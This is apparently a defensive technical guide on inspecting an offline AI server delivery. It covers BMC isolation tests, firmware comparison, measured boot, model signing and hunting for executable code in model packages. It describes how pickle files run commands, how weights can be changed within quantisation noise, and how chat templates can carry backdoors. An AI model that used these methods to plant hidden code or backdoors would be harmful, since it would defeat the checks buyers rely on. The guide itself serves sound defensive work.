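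Other manufacturers have similar arrangements. According to TrueNAS's *IPMI*, the remote management controller in its storage servers by default chooses whichever socket has a link when someone first plugs the server in. Intel's *How to Make Sure That the BMC Dedicated LAN Port Is Used* deals with a BMC that moved to a newly added network card. HPE's *Check the BMC Failover Mode* tells administrators to disable failover on BMCs made by Gigabyte, which may otherwise request an address on the wrong part of the network. All three are ordinary support documents, and none describes an attack.

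The buyer should select the dedicated socket and turn failover off. Lenovo's *Network Settings*, for example, lists "None" as a choice for the server's failover rule.

The buyer then tests the setting. A technician disconnects the management cable, connects the ordinary sockets to an isolated switch, and shuts the server down but leaves it plugged in. The operating system is no longer running, so any traffic must come from the BMC or from a network card's firmware. The switch records each sender's hardware address, and the technician looks for the BMC's, which appears on its settings page and often on a label. A BMC with a fixed network address may send nothing until another machine contacts it, so the technician also sends requests to that address. The technician should repeat the test with the server running.

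A pass shows that the BMC followed its settings during the test. Malicious firmware could ignore them later. To protect against that, a buyer has to make sure that none of the server's cables, including the ordinary ones, leads to an outside network.

### Recording versions and reading the firmware

To begin the inspection, a technician uses the BMC's management interface and the manufacturer's tools to record the firmware version of every part, then compares each version with the manufacturer's list of current releases. This quickly finds old firmware with known flaws. It is a weak test for tampering, because the firmware supplies its own version number, and someone who alters the firmware can leave that number unchanged.

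The next step is to copy the firmware. Boot firmware and BMC firmware are usually stored in flash chips, which keep their contents without power. A technician can read these chips in two ways.

The easier way is to copy the chip's contents through the running system. A program requests them from the BMC or the mainboard and saves them to a file. A buyer can do this on many servers at once without opening them. However, the request passes through the firmware under inspection, and compromised firmware can return a stored clean copy.

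Reading the chip directly is more reliable. The technician disconnects the power, attaches a clip to the chip's pins and copies the contents with a small device called a programmer. The server's firmware isn't running, so it can't change the result. The technician reads the chip twice and compares the hashes, because a loose clip causes errors. If the pins are out of reach, someone has to unsolder the chip from the board.

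Direct reading also misses some firmware. It covers only the chip the technician has connected to, and some processors keep part of their firmware inside their own package, where a clip can't reach it. A sensible compromise is to read every server's firmware through the running system, and to read the BMC and boot chips directly on a random sample of servers and any that look unusual.

### Comparing the copy with a reference

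A copy is useful only if the buyer has something to compare it with. The manufacturer may publish a hash for the update file, but the hash of a whole flash chip will rarely match it, because the chip also holds settings, logs and serial numbers that differ between servers. The buyer therefore compares each code region with the same region in an official file of the same version.

According to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), the signed regions of the BMC firmware for one Supermicro board include a 0.7 MB program that starts the BMC, a 3.3 MB Linux kernel and a 41 MB file system. The manufacturer's signature does not cover at least one other region. The technician can hash the kernel and the file system separately, and should check that any space the manufacturer leaves empty really is empty.

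If the manufacturer provides no file, the buyer can compare the firmware of the eight servers with each other, with the same limitation as comparing their boards. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), the NIST guide SP 1800-34 that tested the Dell and HPE servers, also allows buyers to record their own baseline. This baseline shows whether anything changed after it was recorded, but it will include any compromise already in the firmware.

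When a region doesn't match, an examiner unpacks it. For a BMC, this means extracting the Linux file system and listing every file that is new, missing or different. The examiner looks most closely at programs that run at start-up, scheduled tasks, network addresses and added certificates. One changed file among thousands is easy to find if there is an official copy to compare against, but without that copy the examiner has to work out what every file does.

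The examiner should check the settings just as carefully, including each address and user account, even though there is no reference value to compare them against. An outside mail server in the alert settings may be enough to create a callback without any malicious code.

A difference may have an innocent explanation, as with unfamiliar parts on a board. The buyer should keep the original copy until the manufacturer has explained the difference, because replacing the firmware destroys the evidence.

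### Replacing the firmware and locking the settings

Some buyers replace the firmware even if they find nothing wrong. As with other software, they verify the official file before carrying it to the isolated side.

When a technician installs the file through the BMC's own update page, a compromised BMC could report success but keep the old code. Ivanov describes another problem in Supermicro's process, where the BMC checks the new file with a public key taken from the firmware already running, so altered firmware could supply a different key. Writing the official file to the chip with a hardware programmer avoids both problems. The technician then restores the server's serial numbers and hardware addresses, reads the chip back, and compares it with the file.

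Regenscheid's guidance groups these tasks under protection, detection and recovery. Protection includes making sure a device accepts only authentic updates. Detection means noticing when code or important data has changed, and recovery means restoring a sound copy. The guidance is mainly for manufacturers, but buyers can ask for these functions in their orders.

Finally, the administrator replaces default passwords, turns off unused services such as email alerts, and restricts who can install updates. Supermicro offers a "system lockdown" function and "anti-rollback", which prevents a return to older firmware with known flaws. It notes that certain features may not apply to all products, so buyers have to check their model.

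### How altered firmware passed Supermicro's check

The Supermicro cases show why a "signature valid" message may not be enough. In January 2025 Supermicro released patches for three BMC flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. One of them, CVE-2024-10237, could let an attacker install malicious firmware despite the signature check.

Binarly found that the patch for this flaw was incomplete. The signature covered only the parts of an update listed in the update file itself, so an altered file could still pass the signature check. Supermicro numbered this new flaw CVE-2025-7937, and a similar one in other products became CVE-2025-6198. An attacker could use either to install code that remained in the BMC after a restart.

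CVE-2025-6198 also defeated a protection that Supermicro calls a root of trust, a component that the rest of the machine relies on to check other code. On the board that Ivanov tested, the X13SEM-F, the root of trust checked only the first program that the BMC runs at start-up. It did not check the Linux kernel that ran next, so Binarly's altered kernel started normally.

*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Binarly bypassed both patches in the second set too, and that Supermicro released further patches in January 2026. Binarly reviewed the new code and concluded that the flaws were fixed, more than a year after the first disclosure. Ivanov was still concerned that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F the new check ran in a part of the BMC where an attacker who already had full control could bypass it.

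Binarly sells firmware scanning software, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but Supermicro confirmed its findings and patched the flaws. There is no sign that anyone used the 2025 flaws in an attack. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* also reported no evidence of ongoing attacks.

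An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC, or had to trick an administrator into installing the file. That makes an attack over the internet harder, but it hinders a reseller or repair technician less, because they may have the server before the buyer changes the passwords. They would not need to add a chip like the one in the Bloomberg story, so the buyer would see nothing unusual inside the server and would have to read the firmware to find the change.

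### The AMI flaw and the cases of 2026

Attackers did exploit a flaw in another widely used BMC product, AMI's MegaRAC. AMI sells this software to server manufacturers, so the same flaw can appear in machines from several brands. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker bypass the login and received the maximum severity score of 10.0 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Eclypsium, which found the flaw, the attacker could then control the server remotely, alter its firmware or damage it beyond use. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* notes that the flaw resembles one Eclypsium disclosed in 2023.

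NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to act. An isolated management network keeps outside attackers away from the BMC's login page, but an attacker could also use the internal connection between the server and its BMC. Hostile software in the inference engine might therefore be able to reach a BMC that has no network cable attached.

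In June 2026 Supermicro disclosed another BMC flaw, this one in the email service. Staff at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers, found it, and Vulners lists it under *CVE-2026-3820 Supermicro BMC's SMTP service contains a command injection vulnerability*. An attacker with administrator rights could run commands and might permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) describes a further flaw, CVE-2026-3821, which lets an authorised attacker run code on the BMC.

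NVIDIA's equipment also needed updates. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists fixes that NVIDIA released on 28 July for its BlueField and ConnectX network products, the families used in the DGX B300. In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) recorded a serious flaw in the system firmware of the DGX Spark desktop machine.

Each of these flaws could help an attacker install a callback, though none is a callback on its own. They also mean that an offline buyer can't inspect the firmware once and then leave it alone. Someone has to follow the manufacturers' notices from a connected machine and bring updates in by hand, and each update changes the code that the buyer checked.

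### Measured boot

Reading chips by hand is too slow to repeat every day. Measured boot lets a server record which code it has started, so that another machine can check the record. The server usually keeps this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and measurements.

The process works as follows:

1. The server starts with a small piece of code that an attacker should be unable to change.
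2. This code computes the hash of the next program and sends it to the TPM before running that program.
3. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a random number.
5. The TPM signs the recorded measurements together with that number, using a key that stays inside the TPM.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values.

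The random number prevents the server from replaying an old answer. The signed statement is an attestation.

The TPM doesn't simply store each hash, because later code could then overwrite it. It combines the new hash with the value already in its register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose program A starts program B, and someone has altered B. A records the altered hash before B runs. B can add more values to the register, but it can't remove the one already there. To reach the expected final value, it would need to find an input that produces exactly that value, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

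Measured boot runs an altered program but leaves evidence of the change, whereas secure boot refuses to run a program that lacks a valid signature. Both depend on the code and keys at the start of the boot chain. In 2024 Supermicro fixed PKFAIL, a problem in which some products used insecure keys for secure boot that AMI had supplied only as examples.

A matching attestation proves that the measured programs were the expected ones when the server started. It does not cover parts outside the chain or code that an attacker introduces later through a flaw. Secure boot guidance from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, covers all changeable firmware, including the BMC and smaller controllers. The Supermicro board that checked only its first BMC program falls well short of that guidance.

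The group has a related attestation design for parts with their own processors. The server or its BMC finds out which devices are present, collects their measurements, and verifies each device's certificate and signature. It then accepts the device or takes corrective action. If the BMC does the checking, the buyer first has to establish that the BMC is trustworthy. Using a separate verifier on the isolated network avoids relying on the BMC for this check.

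Diamond and colleagues applied the same idea on delivery and during use. Their prototype also collected alerts about changed firmware and swapped parts. Some of the tools were not commercial products, and the guide warns adopters to expect "gaps and challenges". The guide doesn't cover changes to the operating system or protections that a customer can't verify electronically.

### Checking GPUs without NVIDIA's online service

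GPUs have their own firmware and form of attestation. NVIDIA describes this attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for GPU owners. A program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's state, and the GPU signs them with a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The program then sends the signed measurements to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.

That service compares them with Reference Integrity Manifests, files of expected values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Within Fleet Intelligence, attestation works only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and the Vera Rubin generation.

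This procedure requires an outside connection, which an air-gapped buyer can't allow. In principle, the buyer could run the comparison on a local verifier instead of NVIDIA's computers. The verifier would need NVIDIA's root certificate, the right manifests and a recent list of withdrawn certificates, all of which the buyer could carry in as files. The buyer could also carry the signed measurements out to a connected machine and submit them from there, if the service accepts a delay between the random number and the answer.

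NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence covers only the online route, so it doesn't show whether either method works for a DGX B300. The buyer should ask NVIDIA for a supported offline procedure before ordering, and have the supplier demonstrate it with the network disconnected. Checking the GPUs online before moving them into the isolated room is a weaker alternative, because it can't detect later changes.

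### Firmware that the buyer can't judge

Some firmware is encrypted. If every device receives the same encrypted file, the buyer can still compare hashes to detect a change, but can't examine what the code does. If the manufacturer encrypts the file differently for each device, the buyer can't usefully compare hashes either. With undocumented firmware, an examiner may be able to extract the code but not know what processor it runs on or which functions are normal.

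Many smaller parts have no published reference values. A power supply may run firmware that a customer has no practical way to read. Drives vary more, but NIST's prototype included Seagate drives with an interface for attesting their firmware, so a buyer can ask for that function. For the remaining parts, the buyer can record each part's firmware version, buy through a trusted channel and consider what the part could reach. A fan controller with altered firmware can't send data anywhere unless it first compromises the BMC or another connected part.

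The hardest case is official firmware that contains the callback. It passes attestation, hash and signature checks, and all eight servers contain the same code. Only analysis of the code itself might reveal the callback, and even a skilled examiner could miss a small function in a 41 MB file system.

A buyer who can't accept that risk can leave the management sockets empty, turn off sharing and keep the ordinary network isolated. The administrators then lose remote control, so someone has to walk to the server room to restart a machine that has stopped responding. A separate management network with no outside connection preserves remote control, but the computer administrators use on it must not also connect to the internet.

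## Confirming where the files came from

After inspecting the firmware, the buyer needs to know whether the files to be loaded are the ones the supplier released. In the example delivery, these files are the 1 TB model package, the inference engine and the web interface. The buyer can check this by comparing them with a trusted record, without running them or understanding what they do.

### From many files to one signature

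A large model arrives as many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) mentions that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB. A 1 TB model would then have 50 weight files, and the configuration, tokenizer and chat template might add ten small ones. If the supplier signed each file separately, someone could mix files from different releases and every file would still pass its signature check. A single signature over the whole package prevents this.

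The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for such signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering models of any type and size. The program that creates and checks the signatures, model-signing, reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The latest release as of May 2026 was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers still label "alpha".

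The supplier signs a model in four steps:

1. The program computes the hash of every file, usually with the SHA-256 method, which produces 256 bits whatever the file's size.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, separate from the model.

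With 60 files at about 100 characters each, the manifest is roughly 6 KB. The signature covers only the manifest, but it protects the whole terabyte because the manifest holds every file's hash. To replace a file without changing its hash, an attacker would have to try about 2^256 (10^77) candidates.

To verify the model, the buyer runs the same program, which checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file on the disk, and compares the hashes with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing and verifying one of IBM's Granite models, then deleting a configuration file and verifying the model again. The second verification failed.

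Many suppliers don't sign their models and provide only a list of hashes. That works too if the buyer gets the list from a trustworthy source. For a publicly available model, the buyer can check the supplier's files against the original developer's hashes without downloading the terabyte again.

### Key pairs and Sigstore identities

The simplest way to sign files is with a key pair, meaning a private (secret) key and the matching public key. A certificate can connect the public key to a company's name. But anyone who steals the private key can sign files as the supplier until customers find out.

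Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived private keys. The person or program signing the model logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or a company's own login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to delete from. A supplier that monitors the log can notice a signature it did not authorise, such as one by a rogue employee.

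The buyer can confirm that this log contains the signature without downloading the log. The log arranges its entries as a tree, combining each pair of neighbouring hashes into a new hash until a single top hash remains, which the log's operator signs. The signature file includes the neighbouring hash at each level, so the buyer's program can recompute the top hash and compare it with the signed one. For a log with a billion entries, this takes about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is just over a billion. The record also shows when the signing happened, so the buyer can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

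### Verifying without a connection

To verify a model on the isolated side, the buyer carries in:

- the model package and its signature file
- the verification program, with every software library it depends on
- for a key pair, the supplier's public key or certificate
- for Sigstore, a "trusted root" file with the keys of Sigstore's certificate service and log, and a note of the exact identity and login provider to expect

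The expected identity matters because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. A check that accepted any identity would show only that somebody signed the model. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to require a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service.

The software library behind Sigstore verification makes no online log lookups when the signature is in the bundled format, according to a developer in *Pre-PEP discussion*, a thread on the Python language's forum. Updating the trusted root is separate and may need a connection, so the buyer should supply the root as a file and rehearse the check on a disconnected machine.

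An old trusted root can produce misleading results. For a related kind of software signature, GitHub, the code-hosting service, advises exporting a fresh root each time new signed material enters the offline environment, because Sigstore usually changes its keys a few times a year. A buyer with an old root can't tell whether Sigstore has since withdrawn a key. Ordinary key pairs have the same problem, so someone has to check from a connected machine whether the supplier has reported a stolen key.

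It makes sense to verify the files twice. The first check is on the connected machine that downloads them, where the buyer can also look up withdrawn keys. The second is inside the offline environment, because someone could alter the files on the drive in between.

### How long it takes

At an assumed speed of 2 GB/s, hashing the package takes

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 seconds,

or a little over eight minutes. All eight servers can check their own copies at the same time. An early version of the program verified a 14 GB model in 1.8 seconds, according to figures from Sigstore, which is nearly 8 GB/s, although a file already in memory reads faster than one on a disk. A slow USB drive is more of a limit. At 0.2 GB/s the check would take 83 minutes, which is still short enough to run after each delivery.

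### Errors that make a pass worthless

The most serious error is to take the reference hash or public key from the same page as the file, because an attacker who controls the page can replace the file and the hash or key together. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to verify models from the company's NGC catalogue, where it has signed its own models since March 2025. The user downloads the model, signature and certificate from NGC. This protects against later changes to the files, but an attacker with full control of NGC could replace all three.

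A better source for the key is the purchase contract, a printed document, or a phone call to a number the buyer already had. The buyer then uses the same key to check every later delivery. NVIDIA also recommends comparing the verification program's hash with a known value, since a fake program could accept any file.

A buyer who only checks that each file listed in the manifest matches will also miss any extra files in the folder, which the inference engine may load. The model-signing program compares the complete file lists by default, but according to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unsigned files. The signer can also exclude paths from the signature, and newer versions skip those paths automatically during verification. IBM's instructions exclude the folder that the version-control program Git uses, and that folder can contain scripts. The safest approach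 is to copy only the files listed in the manifest into an empty folder and load the model from there.

Sometimes the signature covers too little of the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and metadata files, which publishers often leave unsigned or change after signing. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs stops this attack, but signing only the weights doesn't.

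A buyer can also check one copy and later load another. If a technician verifies the package on a staging machine and then copies it to eight servers, the result applies only to the staging copy. Someone could change a server's copy the next day, or the engine could find an older version in its cache. Maruseac and colleagues therefore recommend checking the signature each time the model is used. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers sign models, but that checking them on the way to the serving machines remains a manual task. The buyer can verify each server's copy just before the engine starts and store it on a disk that the engine can read but not change.

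Finally, the program may report the wrong result. A bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool made it print that verification had passed even when it had failed. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1. To test for such errors, the buyer can change one byte in a spare copy of the model and confirm that the program reports a failure.

### Converted and quantised weights

Buyers often run a model in a different form from the one its developer published. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Reducing a trillion weights from eight bits to four shrinks them from 1 TB to about 500 GB. Quantisation also changes every weight file, so none of the published hashes match. Converting the files to another format changes their hashes too, even if the weights stay the same.

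A signature on the converted files doesn't prove that they match the verified originals, because a different party often does the conversion and can sign an altered model as easily as a faithful one. To confirm the match, the buyer has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

This works only if the conversion is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same bytes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested this for GGUF, a file format widely used to run quantised models on local machines. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face. None recorded the full environment in which the publisher had built and run the conversion program, and only 19 stated the program's version.

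The environment matters because it can affect rounding. A processor can calculate a × b + c by rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one operation and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0100 if the product, 5.6088, is first rounded to 5.61, and 0.00880 if only the final result is rounded. During quantisation, a tiny rounding difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

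Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files from four models. They matched one using only the information on the models' description pages. After they supplied the missing rounding setting and the list of the precision used for each part of the model, seven matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. They never found the environment that had produced the eighth. On ARM processors, five matched. They also had to use the publisher's own calibration file, which identifies the weights that matter most, because recalculating it gave slightly different numbers and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data.

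These comparisons covered the weights but not the file's header. In a GGUF file the header also holds the chat template, so the buyer has to compare the header separately. The tests involved a few model families and one conversion program, so other methods, especially those that run on GPUs, may be harder to reproduce.

It isn't enough for a converted file to be almost the same as the buyer's own. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could change up to about two million of them and stay within the variation they had measured between untampered conversions. A more careful attack changed the model's next word on two of three test prompts without setting off any of their statistical checks.

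The simplest solution is for the buyer to do the conversion. The buyer verifies the original weights and the conversion program, runs the program on an isolated machine, and signs a new manifest for the result. The result doesn't have to match anyone else's converted file. Running the conversion twice is a useful check for accidental errors, since Liu and Tsai got identical files from ten repeated runs on the same machine with the same program.

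### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files exactly match what the holder of a particular key or account signed. It does not prove that the signer is honest or that nobody altered the files before they were signed, as attackers did in the SUNBURST case.

An attacker who can't forge a signature might still deliver an older, validly signed version with a known flaw, so the buyer has to check that the delivered version is the one ordered. A signature also doesn't show how the supplier made the model. The signed files could still contain code or a model backdoor, which need their own checks.

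### Records for the surrounding software

The inference engine and the web interface bring in many other programs and libraries, often from hundreds of developers. Two further records help the buyer trace this software. ralphbean explains in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion for the model-signing project, that these records can use the same signed format as a model signature.

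A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. For an AI model, it can also include the training datasets and any earlier model the current one is based on. When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the buyer can search the list instead of every server. However, the supplier writes the list and may leave something out. The buyer can compare it with the installed packages, but even a complete list doesn't show what each component does.

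Build provenance is a record of how a program was made. It identifies the source code, the build service and the hash of the finished file. The main standard for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends storing provenance in a common signed format. At SLSA's build level 1, a provenance record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't easily build a program on a private laptop and claim that the service built it. Level 3 adds protections that keep one build from influencing another or reaching the signing key.

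To use provenance, the buyer checks the signature, compares the recorded hash with the file's hash, and confirms that the source and build service are the expected ones. GitHub warns that its offline check can't detect whether a different project has taken over an old project's name, so it advises comparing the project's permanent ID number.

If a build service works correctly, provenance shows which source code produced a program. The buyer could then have someone review that code. Two well-known cases show why even a careful review can miss a backdoor.

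### Why reading the source code is not enough

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. It relies on the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson's altered compiler detected when it was compiling the login program and added a secret password. It also detected when it was compiling a new copy of itself and added both alterations to the copy.

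The attacker can now delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. When the old compiler builds the next one from this clean source, it puts the backdoor back in. Someone could read the source of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the buyer suspects compiler A but has its source code. The buyer compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T, to get a new compiler, B. B should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because T translates code differently. The buyer then compiles the same source with B. If A has no backdoor and the process is deterministic, the result is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, the result differs. The attacker could avoid detection only by also putting a matching backdoor into T.

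In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, released two versions containing a backdoor, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years. The main malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that extracted it and added it to the finished library was in the release archives but not in the public source repository.

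On some Linux systems, the server program for remote logins loads this library. The backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands on those systems. It waited for an incoming connection instead of making one, so a recording of outgoing traffic wouldn't have revealed it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not their main stable releases.

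Reviewing the public repository would have missed the script, and most people would not think to review test data. The releases also had valid signatures, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. A bill of materials could not have exposed the backdoor beforehand, but it helped afterwards by showing who had the two affected versions.

Reproducible builds address part of this problem. A build is reproducible if independent people can compile the same source and get exactly the same file. Developers have to remove accidental differences such as timestamps, folder names and the order in which the computer lists files, or record the build environment so that others can recreate it. According to Liu and Tsai, over 96% of the packages in one version of the Linux distribution Debian pass its reproducibility tests.

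Requiring the supplier's file to match several independent builds would catch an attacker who altered only the supplier's build machine. But rebuilding XZ from the official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Only a comparison with a build from the public repository could have exposed the difference, but release archives commonly differed from repositories because they often contain automatically generated scripts.

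The practical choice for an offline buyer is an inference engine with public source code and reproducible builds, and to have at least two parties rebuild it. Outside parties can't check closed software this way, so the buyer depends on the supplier's own checks.

### Why repeating the training is different

In principle, a buyer could check a model's weights by repeating the training and comparing the results, but training a large model is much harder to repeat than compiling a program.

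Rounding is again one difficulty. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different hardware adds them in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that, as a result, someone who follows a published training recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful settings can make training repeatable on one type of machine with one software version, but generally not across different ones.

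The cost is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the model uses 40 billion of its trillion weights for each piece of text, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion pieces. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per piece:

6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

If each of the buyer's 64 GPUs performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the run takes about 650 days. The buyer would also need the training data, which most suppliers don't release.

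Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model called Open-1B to show how people could audit training in small parts. They fixed the order of every calculation and published the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, and many people together could check the whole run. Open-1B has 1.6 billion weights, roughly one six-hundredth of the number in the example delivery. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't verify a model that a supplier has already trained without it.

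### Which checks an update reopens

Each new release needs its own signature check, even if the supplier calls the change minor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) may alter only some of the weights but still requires new measurements and a new signature.

The old manifest reduces the work of searching for hidden code. If 57 of 60 files have the same hashes as before, only three need a fresh inspection. The manifest doesn't reduce the work of checking the model's behaviour, because a change in one weight file can affect any answer.

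| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights | Signature and manifest, any conversion, tests of the model's behaviour |
| Configuration or chat template | Signature and manifest, search for code, monitored run |
| Inference engine or web interface | Signature, bill of materials, build provenance, monitored run |
| Operating system or drivers | Signature, boot measurements, monitored run |
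| Firmware | Comparison with reference values, BMC network test, monitored run |
| Replaced hardware | Visual inspection, search for radios, firmware checks |
| Supplier's signing key | Confirmation of the new key through a separate route |

A change of signing key deserves particular suspicion, because an attacker who can't use the supplier's old key might announce a fake new one. The supplier can sign the new key with the old one, but if it is replacing the old key because someone stole it, that signature doesn't prove the new key is genuine, and the buyer has to confirm the new key with a person at the supplier.

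## Looking for code inside the model package

A valid signature shows who approved the files, but an approved file can still contain a program. The buyer therefore checks whether anything in the model package could run on the servers when the inference engine loads it. The answer depends mostly on the formats of the 60 files in the example delivery.

### How loading a file can run a program

A model file must hold both numbers and the information the engine uses to group them into arrays. Some formats only describe the arrays, while others hold instructions for rebuilding them, and whoever writes the file chooses those instructions.

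Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file consists of instructions. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the pickle loader as a small virtual machine. It carries out the instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile in which each new item goes on top. Most instructions only add a number or piece of text to the stack, or combine items into a list. But a pickle file can also import a Python function by name and call it.

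A harmless example takes four steps:

1. Import the function "print", which displays text.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Pack the text into a list of arguments.
4. Call the function with those arguments.

Loading this file displays "hello" on the screen. If the file instead names a function that runs operating system commands, the same four steps run a command of the attacker's choice. That command runs before the model processes any text, and it has all the permissions of the program that loads the file.

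A buyer can't treat every function call as an attack, because PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, needs function calls to rebuild its arrays. Security researchers have warned about the danger of malicious calls since 2011. On Hugging Face they have found pickle files that steal passwords or open a "reverse shell", a callback from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it.

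Pickle is still common. In March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of the popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The newer count leaves out older repositories, so the two figures don't show how quickly pickle use is declining.

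Developers now release most large language models in safer formats, but people who fine-tune them sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings. The engine doesn't need that file, so the buyer can delete it.

### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. It stores only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a header. The file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the header's length. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the tensor data comes after the header. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

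This fixed layout lets the buyer check a file with simple arithmetic. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers takes up

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes,

so the start and end positions in the header must be exactly that far apart. The size of the whole file must equal eight bytes plus the header plus all the tensors. If it doesn't, someone has damaged or altered the file.

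GGUF, the single-file format for quantised models, contains a short header, a block of metadata and the weights, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The metadata includes the model's settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. The template is a small program written in Jinja2, which has conditions and loops, and the engine runs it for every request.

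In either format, someone could hide a program in the weights by changing the last binary digit of each number, which barely affects the model. A trillion weights could hold 125 GB of hidden data this way. The hidden program does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it, so the buyer concentrates on finding that other program.

### Python code in the package

Some packages include Python files because the loading library doesn't yet support the model's design. The configuration file names the Python file to use. Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM run such files only if the operator turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting, which is off by default. Despite the name, the setting also applies to code in a local folder. Turning it on gives the package's code the same access to the server as the engine.

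A package may also list other software to install. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) found such a list in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. The listed software usually comes from a public index where anyone can publish, and a Python package can run code as soon as someone installs it. An offline buyer should ignore the list and install only software that has passed the earlier checks on origin.

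The safest option is to choose an engine with built-in support for the model and delete the package's Python files. If the model won't run without them, a programmer has to read them all, looking for code that opens network connections, starts other programs, reads files outside the package, or turns text into new code. The XZ backdoor showed that a careful reader can still miss something, so the buyer can be less sure that a model that needs its own code has no hidden connections.

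### Going through the files

The buyer can check the package in five steps:

1. List every file and identify its format from its contents.
2. Refuse pickle files, or convert them on a disposable, isolated machine.
3. Read all the code, configuration files and templates.
4. Compare the chat template with the publisher's original.
5. Load the model with remote code turned off.

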